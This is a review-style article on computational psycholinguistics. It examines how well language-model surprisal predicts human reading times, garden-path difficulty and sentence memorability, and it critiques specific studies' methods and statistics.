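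Michaelov and Levy first tested n-gram counts directly. They averaged the reading times for each word in the Provo corpus, in which 470 people read 55 short passages. They took counts from six collections of text, the largest containing trillions of tokens. Surprisal based on single words or pairs generally correlated better with reading times than surprisal based on any longer sequence. For single words and pairs, counts from larger collections worked as well or slightly better. More text therefore does not in itself make predictions of reading times worse, at least for a model that can only learn short patterns.

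At each saved stage of the Pythia models' training, they then calculated how closely the model's surprisal matched reading times and how closely it matched n-gram surprisal. The two measures rose and fell together, and both peaked at about the stage where Oh and Schuler had found the best fit. A third experiment added two more model families and GECO, a dataset of 14 people reading a whole novel. For gaze duration, when the n-grams were word pairs, the correlation between the two trajectories was at least 0.967 in every combination of model family and dataset.

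Those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare two curves that both rise early in training and then fall. Any other property of the models that peaked at the same time would correlate just as well. The analysis also used plain correlations with reading time, without controlling for word length or frequency, so part of the result reflects the fact that people read common words faster. Word frequency doesn't explain all of it, however, since in the Pythia models' fit to gaze durations in GECO, the correlation was 0.967 for word pairs but only 0.377 for single words.

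Inverse scaling also appears in go-past times, which include rereading. Michaelov and Levy reply that first-pass time makes up most of go-past time, since readers fixate most words only once on the first pass (83% in Provo and 89% in GECO). Self-paced reading times are harder for them to explain, because larger models also fitted those worse, and the limits on planning an eye movement do not apply directly to key presses.

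Brain responses may help to decide between the explanations. Michaelov and Levy cite work in which better language models were better at predicting the N400, a brain response to words, but not reading times. If large models had become generally unlike people because they know or remember too much, they should also have become worse at predicting the N400. An explanation specific to eye movements fits both results. But the difference might also come from the unnatural way people read in most N400 experiments.

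### What happens when researchers weaken a model's memory?

Several experiments suggest that weakening models' access to distant words improves their fit to reading times, as we would expect if the models remember too much of the text or rely too little on short-range statistics. Oh and Schuler describe work by Tatsuki Kuribayashi and others that limited the context to the most recent words. The truncated models underestimated English and Japanese reading times less than models with the full context did.

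Other attempts let distant words fade gradually, with less consistent results. *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* (Thamma and Heilbron, 2025) reviews two of them. Andrea de Varda and Marco Marelli added a recency bias to GPT-2 models that had already been trained, which improved their fit to reading times. But they had tuned the bias to reading times, and the best setting was very weak. When Christian Clark, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler trained models with the same kind of bias from the start, it did not measurably help, although a different bias called ALiBi did. ALiBi reduces attention in proportion to distance, at a different rate in each attention head, and tends to work over longer stretches of text than human working memory.

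Thamma and Heilbron wanted a bias that resembled human forgetting and that nobody had tuned to reading times. They multiplied each attention weight by a retention factor that depends only on d, the distance of the earlier token:

retention(d) = 1 if d < E

retention(d) = 1 − [(d − E + 1) / (n − E)]^(1/(eα)) otherwise

Here E is the length of a buffer in which memory is perfect, n is the length of the context window, α sets how strongly memory decays and e is the constant 2.718. The main version used an E of 10 tokens and an α of 2. With an illustrative window of 256 tokens, a token 10 places back keeps 64% of its weight, one 50 places back 28% and one 100 places back 17%.

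The models were small Transformers trained on 10 million or 100 million words of BabyLM text, much of it transcribed speech. Each network with fading memory was paired with a network with perfect memory that started from the same random numbers and received the same text in the same order. The main comparisons used ten such pairs.

Without the buffer, fading memory made next-word prediction worse, and the networks began to misspell words because they lost track of the pieces. Networks with the buffer predicted text slightly but consistently better than their twins, by about 0.03 bits per token with 100 million words of training data. They also did better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical near-copy. Their accuracy was 1.0 percentage point higher after training on 10 million words and 2.3 points higher after 100 million.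 Most of what determines the next word is nearby, and Thamma and Heilbron suggest that the decay saves a network from having to learn this from limited data.

Yet the same networks predicted reading times worse. This held in the Natural Stories and Dundee corpora, with both amounts of training text, and with two kinds of baseline. The regressions controlled for the length and frequency of each word and the two words before it.

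None of the existing explanations easily accounts for this result. The networks had learned from 10 million or 100 million words, so a superhuman amount of training cannot be the cause. The fit worsened mostly on rare words, as the stored-knowledge explanation would predict, but not because the predicted reading times for those words were too short. The result also counts against perfect memory as the cause, since weakening the networks' memory made the fit worse. It is hard to reconcile with the n-gram explanation too, because the buffer preserved roughly the last three to seven words while everything earlier faded, which should have pushed the networks towards short-range statistics. Thamma and Heilbron did not measure whether it did.

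The decay in these models is a crude version of human forgetting because it depends only on how far back a word is, whereas people may remember an important name and forget the filler words around it. A network can also learn to compensate for fading memory, but only if its memory fades during training, which may explain why experiments with finished models gave different results.

People forget the exact words they read, so the network with fading memory is more human-like in this respect than the one with perfect memory. It also learned grammar better, yet the network with perfect memory predicted reading times better. Better predictions of reading times are therefore not a reliable sign that a model works more like a reader, and making a model more like a reader in one respect need not improve its predictions.

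### The direction depends on the text

Most of the evidence for inverse scaling comes from English. Zhu and colleagues trained a Chinese counterpart of Pythia in five sizes, each on about 30 billion tokens, and saved 40 copies of each model during training. They tested whether the models' surprisal improved predictions of eye movements in three datasets of Chinese reading, over a baseline that included word length and frequency. Earlier studies had found no reliable effect of surprisal in Chinese, but in this study it improved the predictions in all three datasets at every stage of training.

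The effect of model size differed between the collections. The table shows the gain in log-likelihood for total reading time from models late in training. The collections differ greatly in size, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Text | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel (GECO-CN) | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports (HKP) | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
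| Encyclopaedia-style passages (MECO) | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

For the novel, larger models predicted reading times better throughout. For the news reports, medium-sized models did best, and the fit of the largest peaked after about 2.5 billion training tokens, close to Oh and Schuler's figure for English. For the encyclopaedia-style passages, the largest model's final gain was little more than a quarter of the smallest model's.

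Zhu and colleagues used the same data to test the n-gram explanation. In the news reports and, with some exceptions, the encyclopaedia-style passages, models with more n-gram-like surprisal fitted reading times better, as Michaelov and Levy would predict. In the novel, such models fitted reading times worse. As the largest model was trained, its resemblance to three-word statistics fell equally in the novel and the news reports. But its predictive power dropped from its peak by at most 3% in the novel and by 24 to 41% in the news reports, depending on the reading measure. Moving away from n-gram statistics is therefore not enough to make a model much worse at predicting reading times.

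Fiction does not seem to explain the difference, although the novel was the only narrative. The novel was Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, and Michaelov and Levy found the usual advantage for n-gram-like models in GECO, whose readers read the same book in English. The Chinese n-gram counts came from Wikipedia, whose language is further from a detective story than from news or encyclopaedia articles, so the study may not have tested the n-gram explanation fairly. That would not explain why larger models predicted reading times better, because this result does not involve the n-gram counts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their data do not yet explain the difference, and warn against drawing conclusions about model size from a single collection.

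### Looking inside the larger models

All these comparisons take surprisal from a model's last layer. A technique called the logit lens gives a separate surprisal for each layer by applying the model's final step, which turns a vector into word probabilities, to the vectors from earlier layers. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (Hayakawa and Saggion, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Kuribayashi and others that used this technique. In that study, surprisal from inner layers could predict reading times better than surprisal from the last layer. Shallower layers did best for fast measures such as gaze duration, and deeper layers for slower ones such as the N400. On this evidence, part of the large models' poor fit may come from measuring surprisal only at the last layer. A large model's inner layers could contain expectations closer to a reader's, which later layers then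 refine beyond what readers can do.

Hayakawa and Saggion asked whether the best depth also depends on the reader. They used 12 models of 4 to 72 billion parameters and the eye movements of people reading English as a second language, and compared 276 readers with large vocabularies with 228 who had small ones. To summarise where predictive power lies, they averaged the layer numbers, weighted each by its gain in log-likelihood, and divided by the number of layers:

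depth = Σ (layer number × gain) / (number of layers × Σ gain)

Depth runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means that later layers predict best. For gaze duration, depth was greater for readers with small vocabularies than for those with large ones in 10 of the 12 models. The average difference was 0.024, or about two layers in an 80-layer model. For total reading time, the groups barely differed. Hayakawa and Saggion suggest that less proficient readers may rely on context earlier because they recognise words less easily. For readers with large vocabularies, depth was greater for total reading time than for gaze duration in all 12 models, which fits the earlier finding about fast and slow measures.

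Choosing a better layer improves predictions only slightly. Hayakawa and Saggion picked the best layer using 11 of the 12 texts and tested it on the remaining one. It beat the last layer in 21 of 24 comparisons. But even in the best case, for readers with small vocabularies, the typical error in predicting gaze duration fell only from about 9.0% to 8.7%, compared with using word length and frequency alone.

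The inner layers' probabilities also don't always resemble a reader's expectations. One test passage says that sleep "also improves concentration and mental alertness". In the layer that Hayakawa and Saggion selected from an 80-layer Llama model, "and" had a surprisal of 9.5, compared with 1.7 in the last layer, and "sleep" had a surprisal of 13.0, compared with 1.3. Yet the gaze durations predicted for "sleep" from the two layers were about 287 and 279 milliseconds, both well above the 240 milliseconds that readers took.

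## Do language models find hard the sentences that readers find hard?

Ordinary text is a weak test of how much of reading difficulty comes from predictability, because newspapers, stories and encyclopaedia articles consist mostly of simple sentences, and the few difficult ones barely affect the overall fit. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, found that on ordinary sentences, adding surprisal to word length, frequency and position explained hardly any more of the differences in reading time between words.

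A stronger test uses pairs of sentences that contain the same critical words but differ in how hard their structure is. The best-known examples are garden-path sentences, which are grammatical but tend to mislead readers about their structure until later words force a correction. Psycholinguists compare each garden-path sentence with a control sentence in which an extra word or comma prevents the mistake. The difference in reading time on the critical words is the garden-path effect.

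### One sentence, word by word

One of the sentences in the study by Huang and colleagues begins "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm". When they reach "fed", most readers assume that the girl is doing the feeding, and "the lamb" fits as the animal she feeds. But this reading leaves "remained" without a subject. The sentence is grammatical only if someone fed the lamb to the girl, so that "fed the lamb" describes her and "remained" is the main verb. The control sentence, "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm", rules out this misreading from the start.

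Many readers never recover from the misreading. When sentences of this type came with a question, such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?", participants answered correctly only 44% of the time.

In two-stage theories, readers commit to one analysis, or a few, and when the next word fits none of them, they need a separate, slow repair process called reanalysis. Surprisal theory has only one stage. Readers keep both analyses open with different probabilities, and "remained" takes longer to read only because it is improbable. Suppose a reader gives the correct analysis a probability of 1/64, and "remained" has a probability of 1/8 on that analysis and almost zero on the other. Its overall probability is about 1/64 × 1/8, or 1/512, which is 9 bits of surprisal. In the control sentence, only the correct analysis is possible, so "remained" has 3 bits of surprisal, and the garden path adds the other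 6.

### From bits to milliseconds

If every bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time, researchers can measure that amount on ordinary sentences and use it to predict the garden-path effect. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, did this with existing self-paced reading data from experiments that mixed garden-path sentences with unambiguous filler sentences. They calculated surprisal with a recurrent network trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia.

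In the filler sentences, each bit of a word's surprisal added 1.10 milliseconds to the reading time of the next word, 0.37 to the one after that and 0.39 to the third. The total is about 2 milliseconds per bit, roughly half of what Smith and Levy found. At this rate, the 6 extra bits in our example should add 12 milliseconds.

The three types of garden-path sentence left out "who was" (a reduced relative, such as "The girl fed the lamb remained"), a comma ("When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm") or the word "that" ("The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm"). People slowed down by an average of 22 milliseconds for reduced relatives, 28 for a missing comma and 15 for a missing "that". To explain the 28 milliseconds, the critical word would have to be about 16,000 times less probable in the garden-path sentence than in the control, a difference of 14 bits. The network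 predicted some slowdown for all three types, but far too little.

Van Schijndel and Linzen tested several possible explanations for the network's poor predictions. The network could assign low enough probabilities, since words in the filler sentences regularly had a surprisal above the required 18 bits. It also followed the wrong analysis, as people do. Just before the critical word, it predicted a verb in the control sentences, but punctuation or a preposition in the garden-path sentences. Too much training on complicated sentences is also an unlikely explanation, because a second network did about as poorly after training on soap-opera dialogue, whose sentences average nine words compared with Wikipedia's 27.

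An inaccurate conversion rate cannot explain the failure either. The network's surprisal rose slightly less for a missing comma than for a missing "that", so any single rate of milliseconds per bit would predict a slightly smaller slowdown for the missing comma. People actually slowed down almost twice as much for the missing comma as for the missing "that".

### Two thousand readers

These data came from 224 people for two of the sentence types and 73 others for the third, which was too few to rank the types reliably. Huang and colleagues collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 English speakers on seven constructions, including the same three garden paths. Each person read only four sentences of each kind, because people get used to unusual structures with practice. Between 220 and 440 people read each sentence. The table shows the five constructions with a clear slowdown on the word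 after the critical one, where most of the effects were largest.

| Construction | Example | Change in the control | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative | The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | "who was" before "fed" | 202 ms |
| Missing comma | When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | comma after "attacked" | 150 ms |
| Missing "that" | The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | "that" after "found" | 64 ms |
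| Agreement error | Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working | "doctor" for "doctors" | 57 ms |
| Distant attachment | Janet charmed the executive of the assistants who decides almost everything | "assistant" for "assistants" | 27 ms |

GPT-2's surprisal predicted that readers would slow down by 7 milliseconds on reduced relatives, and surprisal from the Wikipedia network predicted about the same. The observed slowdown was about 30 times as large. Observed slowdowns were also 10 times as large as predicted for a missing "that", 7 times for agreement errors and 5 times for distant attachment. The models' predictions also didn't distinguish the three garden paths, which slowed readers by clearly different amounts. Huang and colleagues doubt that larger models would do better, because larger models fit ordinary reading times worse.

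The last two rows of the table are also relevant to how readers handle ambiguity. An agreement error makes the sentence ungrammatical, so no reanalysis can repair it, yet it slowed readers much less than the two harder garden paths did. We would expect this if reanalysis accounts for most of the slowdown in those garden paths. But readers may also have dismissed "the doctors stops" as a typing error.

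In the last example, "decides" shows that "who" refers to the executive. In the control, "who" could refer to either person. Surprisal theory predicts that the control will be easier than any sentence where "who" can refer to only one of them, because both analyses contribute to the probability of "decides". But people slowed down only when "who" referred to the more distant noun. This is consistent with readers linking "who" to the nearest noun and revising the analysis if it turns out to be wrong.

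Sentences of the same type also varied a great deal. The effect of a missing comma ranged from 59 to 258 milliseconds, and these differences were reliable, since measurements from two halves of the participants closely matched. Within each garden-path type, surprisal accounted for at most about half of the variation that any measure could explain, though this was usually more than word length and frequency accounted for. Surprisal therefore partly predicts which garden-path sentences are harder, even though it badly underestimates how hard they are.

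### Giving grammar more weight

A word can be improbable because it is an odd choice of word or because its grammatical role is unexpected. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, tried to separate the two. Their network predicts both the next word and its supertag, a detailed label for the word's grammatical role. Syntactic surprisal measures how unexpected the label is:

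syntactic surprisal = −log₂ Σ p(tag) × q(tag)

Here q is the probability of each tag before the word appears and p is its probability afterwards. If a tag had a probability of 1/32 and the word makes it certain, syntactic surprisal is 5 bits, however common or rare the word is. Huang and colleagues report that giving this measure more weight brought the predicted garden-path effects somewhat closer to the human ones, but the predictions were still far too small. Arehalli and colleagues warn that this shortfall does not establish that readers use reanalysis, because two-stage theories rarely predict how many milliseconds reanalysis should take.

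Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, point out that if two tags are equally likely both before and after the word appears, syntactic surprisal is 1 bit even though the probabilities have not changed. They add that the measure covers only the current word's role, so it cannot capture that "remained" forces the reader to revise the role of "fed".

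They instead trained a model that assigns probabilities to grammatical structures for the whole sentence, and measured how much each word changes them. This resembles Levy's account of effort as a revision of probabilities, but it leaves out the identity of the words. "The dog chased the table" has a much more surprising ending than "The dog chased the cat", but requires a similar structural update. To measure the update, Zhou and colleagues used the Rényi divergence:

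update = 1/(α − 1) × log₂ Σ p(T) × [p(T) / q(T)]^(α − 1)

Here q(T) and p(T) are the probabilities of a structure T before and after the word. As α approaches 1, the result approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence in Levy's account. A larger α gives more weight to the most likely structures.

On the data from Huang and colleagues, this measure ranked the three types of garden-path sentence in the same order as people did, while ordinary surprisal and syntactic surprisal did not. But three types can be ranked in only six ways. The predicted effects grew with α but were still too small. Within each type, the measure was no better than the others at identifying the harder sentences.

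### Do models keep too many analyses open?

Oh and Linzen suggest that language models find garden-path sentences too easy because the models can consider many structures at once. If readers can hold only a few in mind, they may have dropped the correct structure by the time they reach "remained", which would make the word more surprising. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested this idea in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*

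GPT-2 has no setting for the number of analyses, so they used recurrent neural network grammars, which build explicit grammatical trees as they predict words. Such a network calculates a word's probability by averaging over its analyses:

P(word | context) = Σ P(word | analysis, context) × P(analysis | context)

The researchers trained 20 networks, one for each combination of two text collections, two ways of building trees and five random starting points. They let the networks keep only the most probable analyses after each word, and varied how many were kept from 1 to 1,000.

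As expected, predicted garden-path effects were largest when the networks kept between 2 and 10 analyses, and shrank as the number rose. They were smallest with a single analysis, which was often so poor that the critical word was surprising even in the control sentence. But no setting produced effects nearly as large as those in humans. For ordinary sentences, surprisal predicted reading times better when the networks kept more analyses, which would be odd if readers had a fixed limit of only a few analyses.

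The researchers then removed every analysis that would have turned out to be correct, but even this is not enough. Suppose that "remained" has a probability of 1/8,192, or 13 bits of surprisal, on the wrong analysis in our example. Removing the correct analysis raises the word's surprisal from 9 to 13 bits, so the garden-path effect grows from 6 to 10 bits, or from 12 to 20 milliseconds. An effect of 202 milliseconds would need about 100 bits, which means a probability of less than one in a million trillion trillion.

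The real networks' predictions also fell far short in this condition, because the networks gave the critical word too high a probability even after an analysis that makes it ungrammatical. Limiting the number of analyses, or choosing them differently, therefore cannot close the gap. The result does not rule out a one-stage theory whose word probabilities come from a very different kind of model.

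### Embedded sentences and competing nouns

Some sentences are hard even though they do not mislead the reader. "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" is grammatical, and it means that the dog chased the cat, the cat loved the rat, and the rat ate the malt. When readers reach "ate", they have to pick out "the rat" from several possible subjects. Oh and Linzen report that language models fail to predict how much people slow down at the main verb of such sentences.

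In 2022, Michael Hahn and others reduced the influence of common words that readers are likely to forget, which brought the predictions for the main verb closer to human reading times. But Huang and colleagues argue that imperfect memory would make predictions for garden-path sentences worse. A reader with a hazy memory of "When the girl attacked the lamb" might imagine a comma after "attacked", and then "remained" would cause less trouble.

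Competition between nouns also makes people miss agreement errors. They often accept "The keys on the table is rusty", apparently because they treat "table" as the subject. Suhas Arehalli and Tal Linzen studied this effect, called agreement attraction, in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* (2024). Transformers make far fewer such errors than people do, possibly because their many attention heads can search the earlier text in parallel.

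In 2023 William Timkey and Linzen built a recurrent network with a single attention head, so that it could perform only one search through the earlier words at a time. The network reproduced the interference from similar nouns found in experiments with people. This suggests a more specific claim about human memory than that distant words generally weaken, because it attributes the difficulty to how a reader finds the right noun.

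A milder example is the difference between "The bus driver that the kids followed" and "The bus driver that followed the kids". Surprisal theory predicts that people will slow down at "the kids" in the first version, where the less common structure becomes clear. Huang and colleagues found no clear slowdown there, but people did slow down at "followed", where they must connect the verb to the distant "bus driver". This fits a memory explanation, although some of the delay may have spilled over from "the kids".

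### Is the theory incomplete, or do the models have the wrong expectations?

The shortfall on garden-path sentences could mean that something besides improbable words makes reading difficult. Or surprisal theory could be right, and language models could be poor estimates of what readers expect. Wilcox, Vani and Levy (2021), in *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans*, found the same shortfall in the maze task, in which readers choose the right next word from two options. They still thought that one-stage models might overcome it, especially models with explicit grammatical structure. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested networks with such structure, and these did not overcome the shortfall.

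The best evidence that the models are at fault comes from Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 so that its surprisal, converted into milliseconds, came closer to human reading times for garden-path sentences. They then tested it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs and critical words. For the word after the critical one, the table shows how much of the human slowdown the smallest GPT-2 predicted.

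| Garden path | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative | 7% | 73% |
| Missing comma | 15% | 73% |
| Missing "that" | 19% | 83% |

The effects of fine-tuning generalised beyond the type of sentence used in training. After training on reduced relatives alone, the model predicted a slowdown of 52 milliseconds for a missing "that", up from 10. Fine-tuning on garden-path sentences also improved predictions of reading times in three collections of ordinary text. But it made the model worse at predicting the text itself, by about 0.6 bits per token on Natural Stories.

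Probabilities that fit the garden-path data therefore exist, but this does not show that readers have them, because the model learned them from reading times, which the theory is supposed to explain. Yoshida and colleagues warn that surprisal theory may be impossible to refute if researchers can train a model in any way they like. They suggest limiting the training, for example to the amount of text a person encounters, or requiring evidence that readers represent the competing analyses. On the "bus driver" type of sentence, their best model captured only 22% of the slowdown at the verb, but they had only 24 pairs of these sentences, and more data might change the result. In most cases, fine-tuning also made predictions for ordinary text worse.

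Eye movements distinguish better between the explanations. Self-paced reading hides the earlier words, so a confused reader can only pause. Timkey and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 368 people reading whole sentences from the same benchmark and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. When readers moved forward from the critical word, surprisal largely predicted how much the garden path had slowed them. It did not account for how much more often they looked back, or for the time they spent rereading. The pattern was similar across all the models.

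If the models had only misestimated what readers expect, they should have mispredicted the forward reading times too. The comparison is imperfect because readers who moved forward may have avoided the wrong analysis or failed to notice that it was wrong. Still, the results favour the view that garden-path sentences involve a repair process that surprisal does not measure. For embedded sentences, by contrast, changing the model's memory brought surprisal closer to human reading times.

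Surprisal could still have a place in a two-stage theory. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen suggest that a sudden rise in surprisal might be the signal that starts the repair. Such a theory would also have to specify how readers rebuild the sentence and how long each step takes.

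## Can language models predict what people will remember?

Readers who misunderstand a sentence may also struggle to remember it, so Ulakci, Göbel and Huff (2025) used garden-path sentences in *Towards a psychology of machines* to test whether chat models can predict human memory. They concluded, in the paper's subtitle, that "large language models predict human memory". Studies of individual words and sentences have found less support for this, at least when researchers simply ask a model for its predictions.

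### Fitting and unfitting contexts

The researchers collected 45 garden-path sentences and wrote two context sentences for each, one that fit and one that did not. For example, "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house" followed either "Bill has chronic alcoholism" or "Bill likes to play golf". They asked GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 10, how related the sentences in each pair were and how memorable the second sentence was. They collected 100 responses per pair, 9,000 in all, at a setting that lets the model's answers vary.

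GPT-4 gave higher relatedness and memorability ratings after fitting contexts. The result held when the researchers instead asked how "linked" the sentences were and how "recognizable" the second one was. It also held for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose memorability ratings averaged 5.80 after fitting contexts and 4.90 after unfitting ones.

After the models' ratings were collected, 85 English speakers each read 22 of the pairs, half with fitting contexts, and rated how related the two sentences in each pair were. They then took an unannounced recognition test of 44 garden-path sentences, shown without their contexts. They had already read half of the sentences. Sensitivity (d′) was higher for sentences they had read after a fitting context. The average difference was 0.62 times its standard deviation across participants, a medium-sized effect.

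After unfitting contexts, people remembered a sentence better if human raters had judged it more related to its context, but relatedness made no clear difference after fitting contexts. GPT-4 similarly gave higher memorability ratings to sentences it rated as more related to their context, and this link was stronger after unfitting contexts.

Ulakci and colleagues explain this with cue integration, the idea that memory improves as a person accumulates cues that can bring an item back. If each cue independently succeeds 30% of the time, two cues give a 51% chance of recall, 21 percentage points more than one cue, but a ninth cue raises the chance only from 94% to 96%. A little more relatedness therefore adds almost nothing after a fitting context, which already supplies many cues, while even a weak connection helps after an unfitting one.

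### How much agreement is there?

GPT-4 made a forecast about people's memory and did not have to remember anything itself. Both sentences were in the prompt, and it had no study list, delay or test. The result therefore doesn't show whether anything in the model works like memory.

The forecast was correct about which of two averages would be higher, but a coin toss would get that right half the time, and the result leaves most of the models' ratings untested. Gemini's average memorability ratings for the two contexts differed by 0.9 points, while its ratings within each context had a standard deviation of about 2, so the difference between contexts accounts for only about 5% of the variation in its ratings. The rest includes random variation between repeated answers and all the differences between sentences in the same type of context. When asked about recognisability, GPT-4 answered 1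 practically every time after an unfitting context, so those ratings could not have distinguished a memorable sentence from a forgettable one.

The relationship between context and relatedness is a more demanding test, because a model could easily get it wrong. But the analysis relates GPT-4's memorability ratings to GPT-4's relatedness ratings, and people's memory to people's relatedness ratings. It does not compare GPT-4's rating of a sentence with how well people remembered that sentence. The two patterns also partly differ, because when the regression included relatedness, context still had a clear effect on GPT-4's memorability ratings but not on human memory, although the human analysis had far fewer data points.

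The paper's very large test statistics should not add much confidence, because the analysis treats 100 answers to the same prompt as independent observations. Collecting more answers would make the statistics larger without adding any sentences or models. The sentences also came from published work, so the models' training text may have included them. The abstract's conclusion has become more cautious since the preprint. The preprint, Huff and Ulakçı (2024), *Towards a Psychology of Machines*, stated that the memorability ratings "effectively predicted" human memory, while the journal version has "effectively aligned with".

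### Which context does a false alarm belong to?

The human result raises a problem of its own, because false alarms, unlike hits, do not clearly belong to either context. Participants first read each old sentence after a fitting or an unfitting context, but they see new sentences only at test, without a context. Researchers can use one false-alarm rate for both conditions, or they can assign each new sentence the context it would have had for other participants. Either way, the false-alarm rate cannot reflect any effect of the context on the reader.

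This affects another of the study's findings, that people were more willing to answer "old" to sentences from the fitting condition. The usual measure of this willingness is the response bias c:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative c means a person tends to answer "old". It averaged −0.08 for the fitting condition and 0.13 for the unfitting one. But if both conditions have the same false-alarm rate, only the hit rate can differ between them. Any increase in z(hit rate) then raises d′ by the same amount and lowers c by half as much. For example, if people falsely recognised 30% of the new sentences, the published values of c would correspond to hit rates of 75% and 60%, and to d′ values of about 1.21 and 0.79.

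The published statistics fit this explanation. The t-statistic, which measures how large a difference is relative to its uncertainty, was almost the same size for both measures, at 5.75 for d′ and −5.78 for c. The difference in d′ and the more liberal bias therefore probably both arise because people said "old" to more of the sentences they had read after a fitting context.

That could mean they remembered those sentences better, or that they remembered the topic. Someone who has read about Bill's alcoholism and then about his wine has come across the topic twice, and might accept any sentence about Bill and wine. To find out, researchers could add new sentences that match the contexts people had studied, which would give each context its own false-alarm rate. Ulakci and colleagues mention that sentences in fitting contexts may be easier to read and so feel more familiar later.

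### Judgments of learning

A judgment of learning is a person's estimate, made while studying, of how likely they are to remember something later. In *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*, Huff and Ulakci (2025) repeated the experiment with 78 new participants, who also rated the memorability of each garden-path sentence as they studied it. The researchers compared how well the participants' ratings and those from three OpenAI models predicted which sentences the participants would recognise. The table shows the slope relating memory to the ratings, with its 95% confidence interval. A slope of zero means the ratings did not predict memory.

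| Source of the ratings | Fitting context | Unfitting context |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.167 (0.018 to 0.316) | 0.104 (0.005 to 0.202) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.013 (−0.147 to 0.172) | 0.044 (−0.087 to 0.175) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.026 (−0.143 to 0.194) | 0.016 (−0.108 to 0.139) |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 (−0.159 to 0.248) | 0.027 (−0.090 to 0.143) |

Only the participants' own ratings had slopes reliably above zero. Huff and Ulakci conclude that language models resemble people in how they process the sentences but not in metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They call this monitoring "a uniquely human ability".

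The table does not support such a strong conclusion. Each of the models' six intervals contains the human slope for the same context, so the models could have predicted memory as well as the participants did. The participants' intervals also barely exclude zero. And the paper describes both resampling the data and shuffling the ratings, which are different procedures, so it's hard to know exactly what the intervals measure.

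People also had an advantage that has little to do with metacognition. A participant who was distracted during a sentence, or never worked out what it meant, can give it a low rating and then fail to recognise it. A model has no information about that participant's attention, so its rating can at best reflect how memorable the sentence is for people in general. A fairer comparison would use one group's ratings to predict another group's memory. Huff and Ulakci acknowledge that judging one's own memory differs from rating a sentence for others.

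This study used the same memorability question, word for word, that GPT-4 had answered in the earlier study. Answers to it were interpreted as a successful prediction of memory in the earlier study but as a failure of metacognition in this one. Apart from the model versions, only the analysis changed. The earlier study compared the averages for fitting and unfitting contexts, while this one examined each context separately, which removes the one difference that the models had been shown to predict correctly.

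### Asking about single words and sentences

Forty-five sentences are too few to show whether models can predict memory for individual items. Clark and colleagues used memorability scores for 2,109 words and 2,500 sentences.

These scores come from repeat detection, in which people watch a long sequence of items and press a key whenever one returns. *What makes a word memorable?* (Mahowald, Isola and colleagues, 2014) used an early version in which each word appeared for one second, followed by a 1.4-second pause. The words being tested returned after about 100 others, or roughly four minutes. An item's score falls when people miss its repeat or mistake its first appearance for a repeat. The sentence "Does olive oil work for tanning?" scored 0.98, "The weather was warm and dry" 0.79 and "We want to make it better" 0.56.

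The prompt was more specific than the one about Bill's wine, because it defined a maximally memorable word as one that people always recognise and never confuse with another. Yet the ratings from GPT-4o-mini, Gemma and Qwen had almost no correlation with the human scores, and adding three worked examples to the prompt did not help. Fine-tuning on a quarter of the items made the predictions much more accurate. The table shows the R-squared for each method.

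| Method | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, with or without examples | about 0 | about 0 |
| Regression on a few known predictors | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.53–0.59 | 0.45–0.49 |

The figures in the last row come from items not used in fine-tuning. The word regressions used each word's frequency and its numbers of meanings and synonyms. The sentence regressions used average word frequency, average word memorability and a measure of how unusual the sentence's meaning is. They also had the advantage of being fitted to three quarters of the data.

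An R-squared of 0.45 to 0.49 is better than it looks, because the scores themselves are uncertain. When researchers split the participants into two halves and calculated each sentence's score in both, the scores correlated at 0.56. A standard formula estimates the reliability of the scores from the full group:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.12 / 1.56 ≈ 0.72

No method was likely to achieve an R-squared much above 0.72 with these data, so the fine-tuned models explained about two thirds of the predictable variance and the regression explained a little under half.

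These models were small or medium-sized, and the largest current ones might give better ratings. But the task may be hard for any system that learns from what people write, because people are bad at it too. Clark and colleagues cite a correlation of only 0.24 between people's judgments of how memorable sentences are and the measured scores. For photographs, the correlation was negative. Reading times, by contrast, depend heavily on word length and frequency, which are easy to notice and describe. That may be why asking a model works better for eye movements than for memory.

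Aka, Bhatia and McCoy (2023), in *Semantic determinants of memorability*, compared people's forecasts of which words would be remembered with predictions from word vectors. They had data from experiments on how often people recognised or recalled each of 576 nouns. Nearly a thousand other people read a description of one of these experiments and predicted the results for 24 of the nouns, and the most accurate forecasters earned a bonus. Averaged over about 20 forecasts per word, people's predictions correlated at 0.10 with actual recognition and 0.35 with recall.

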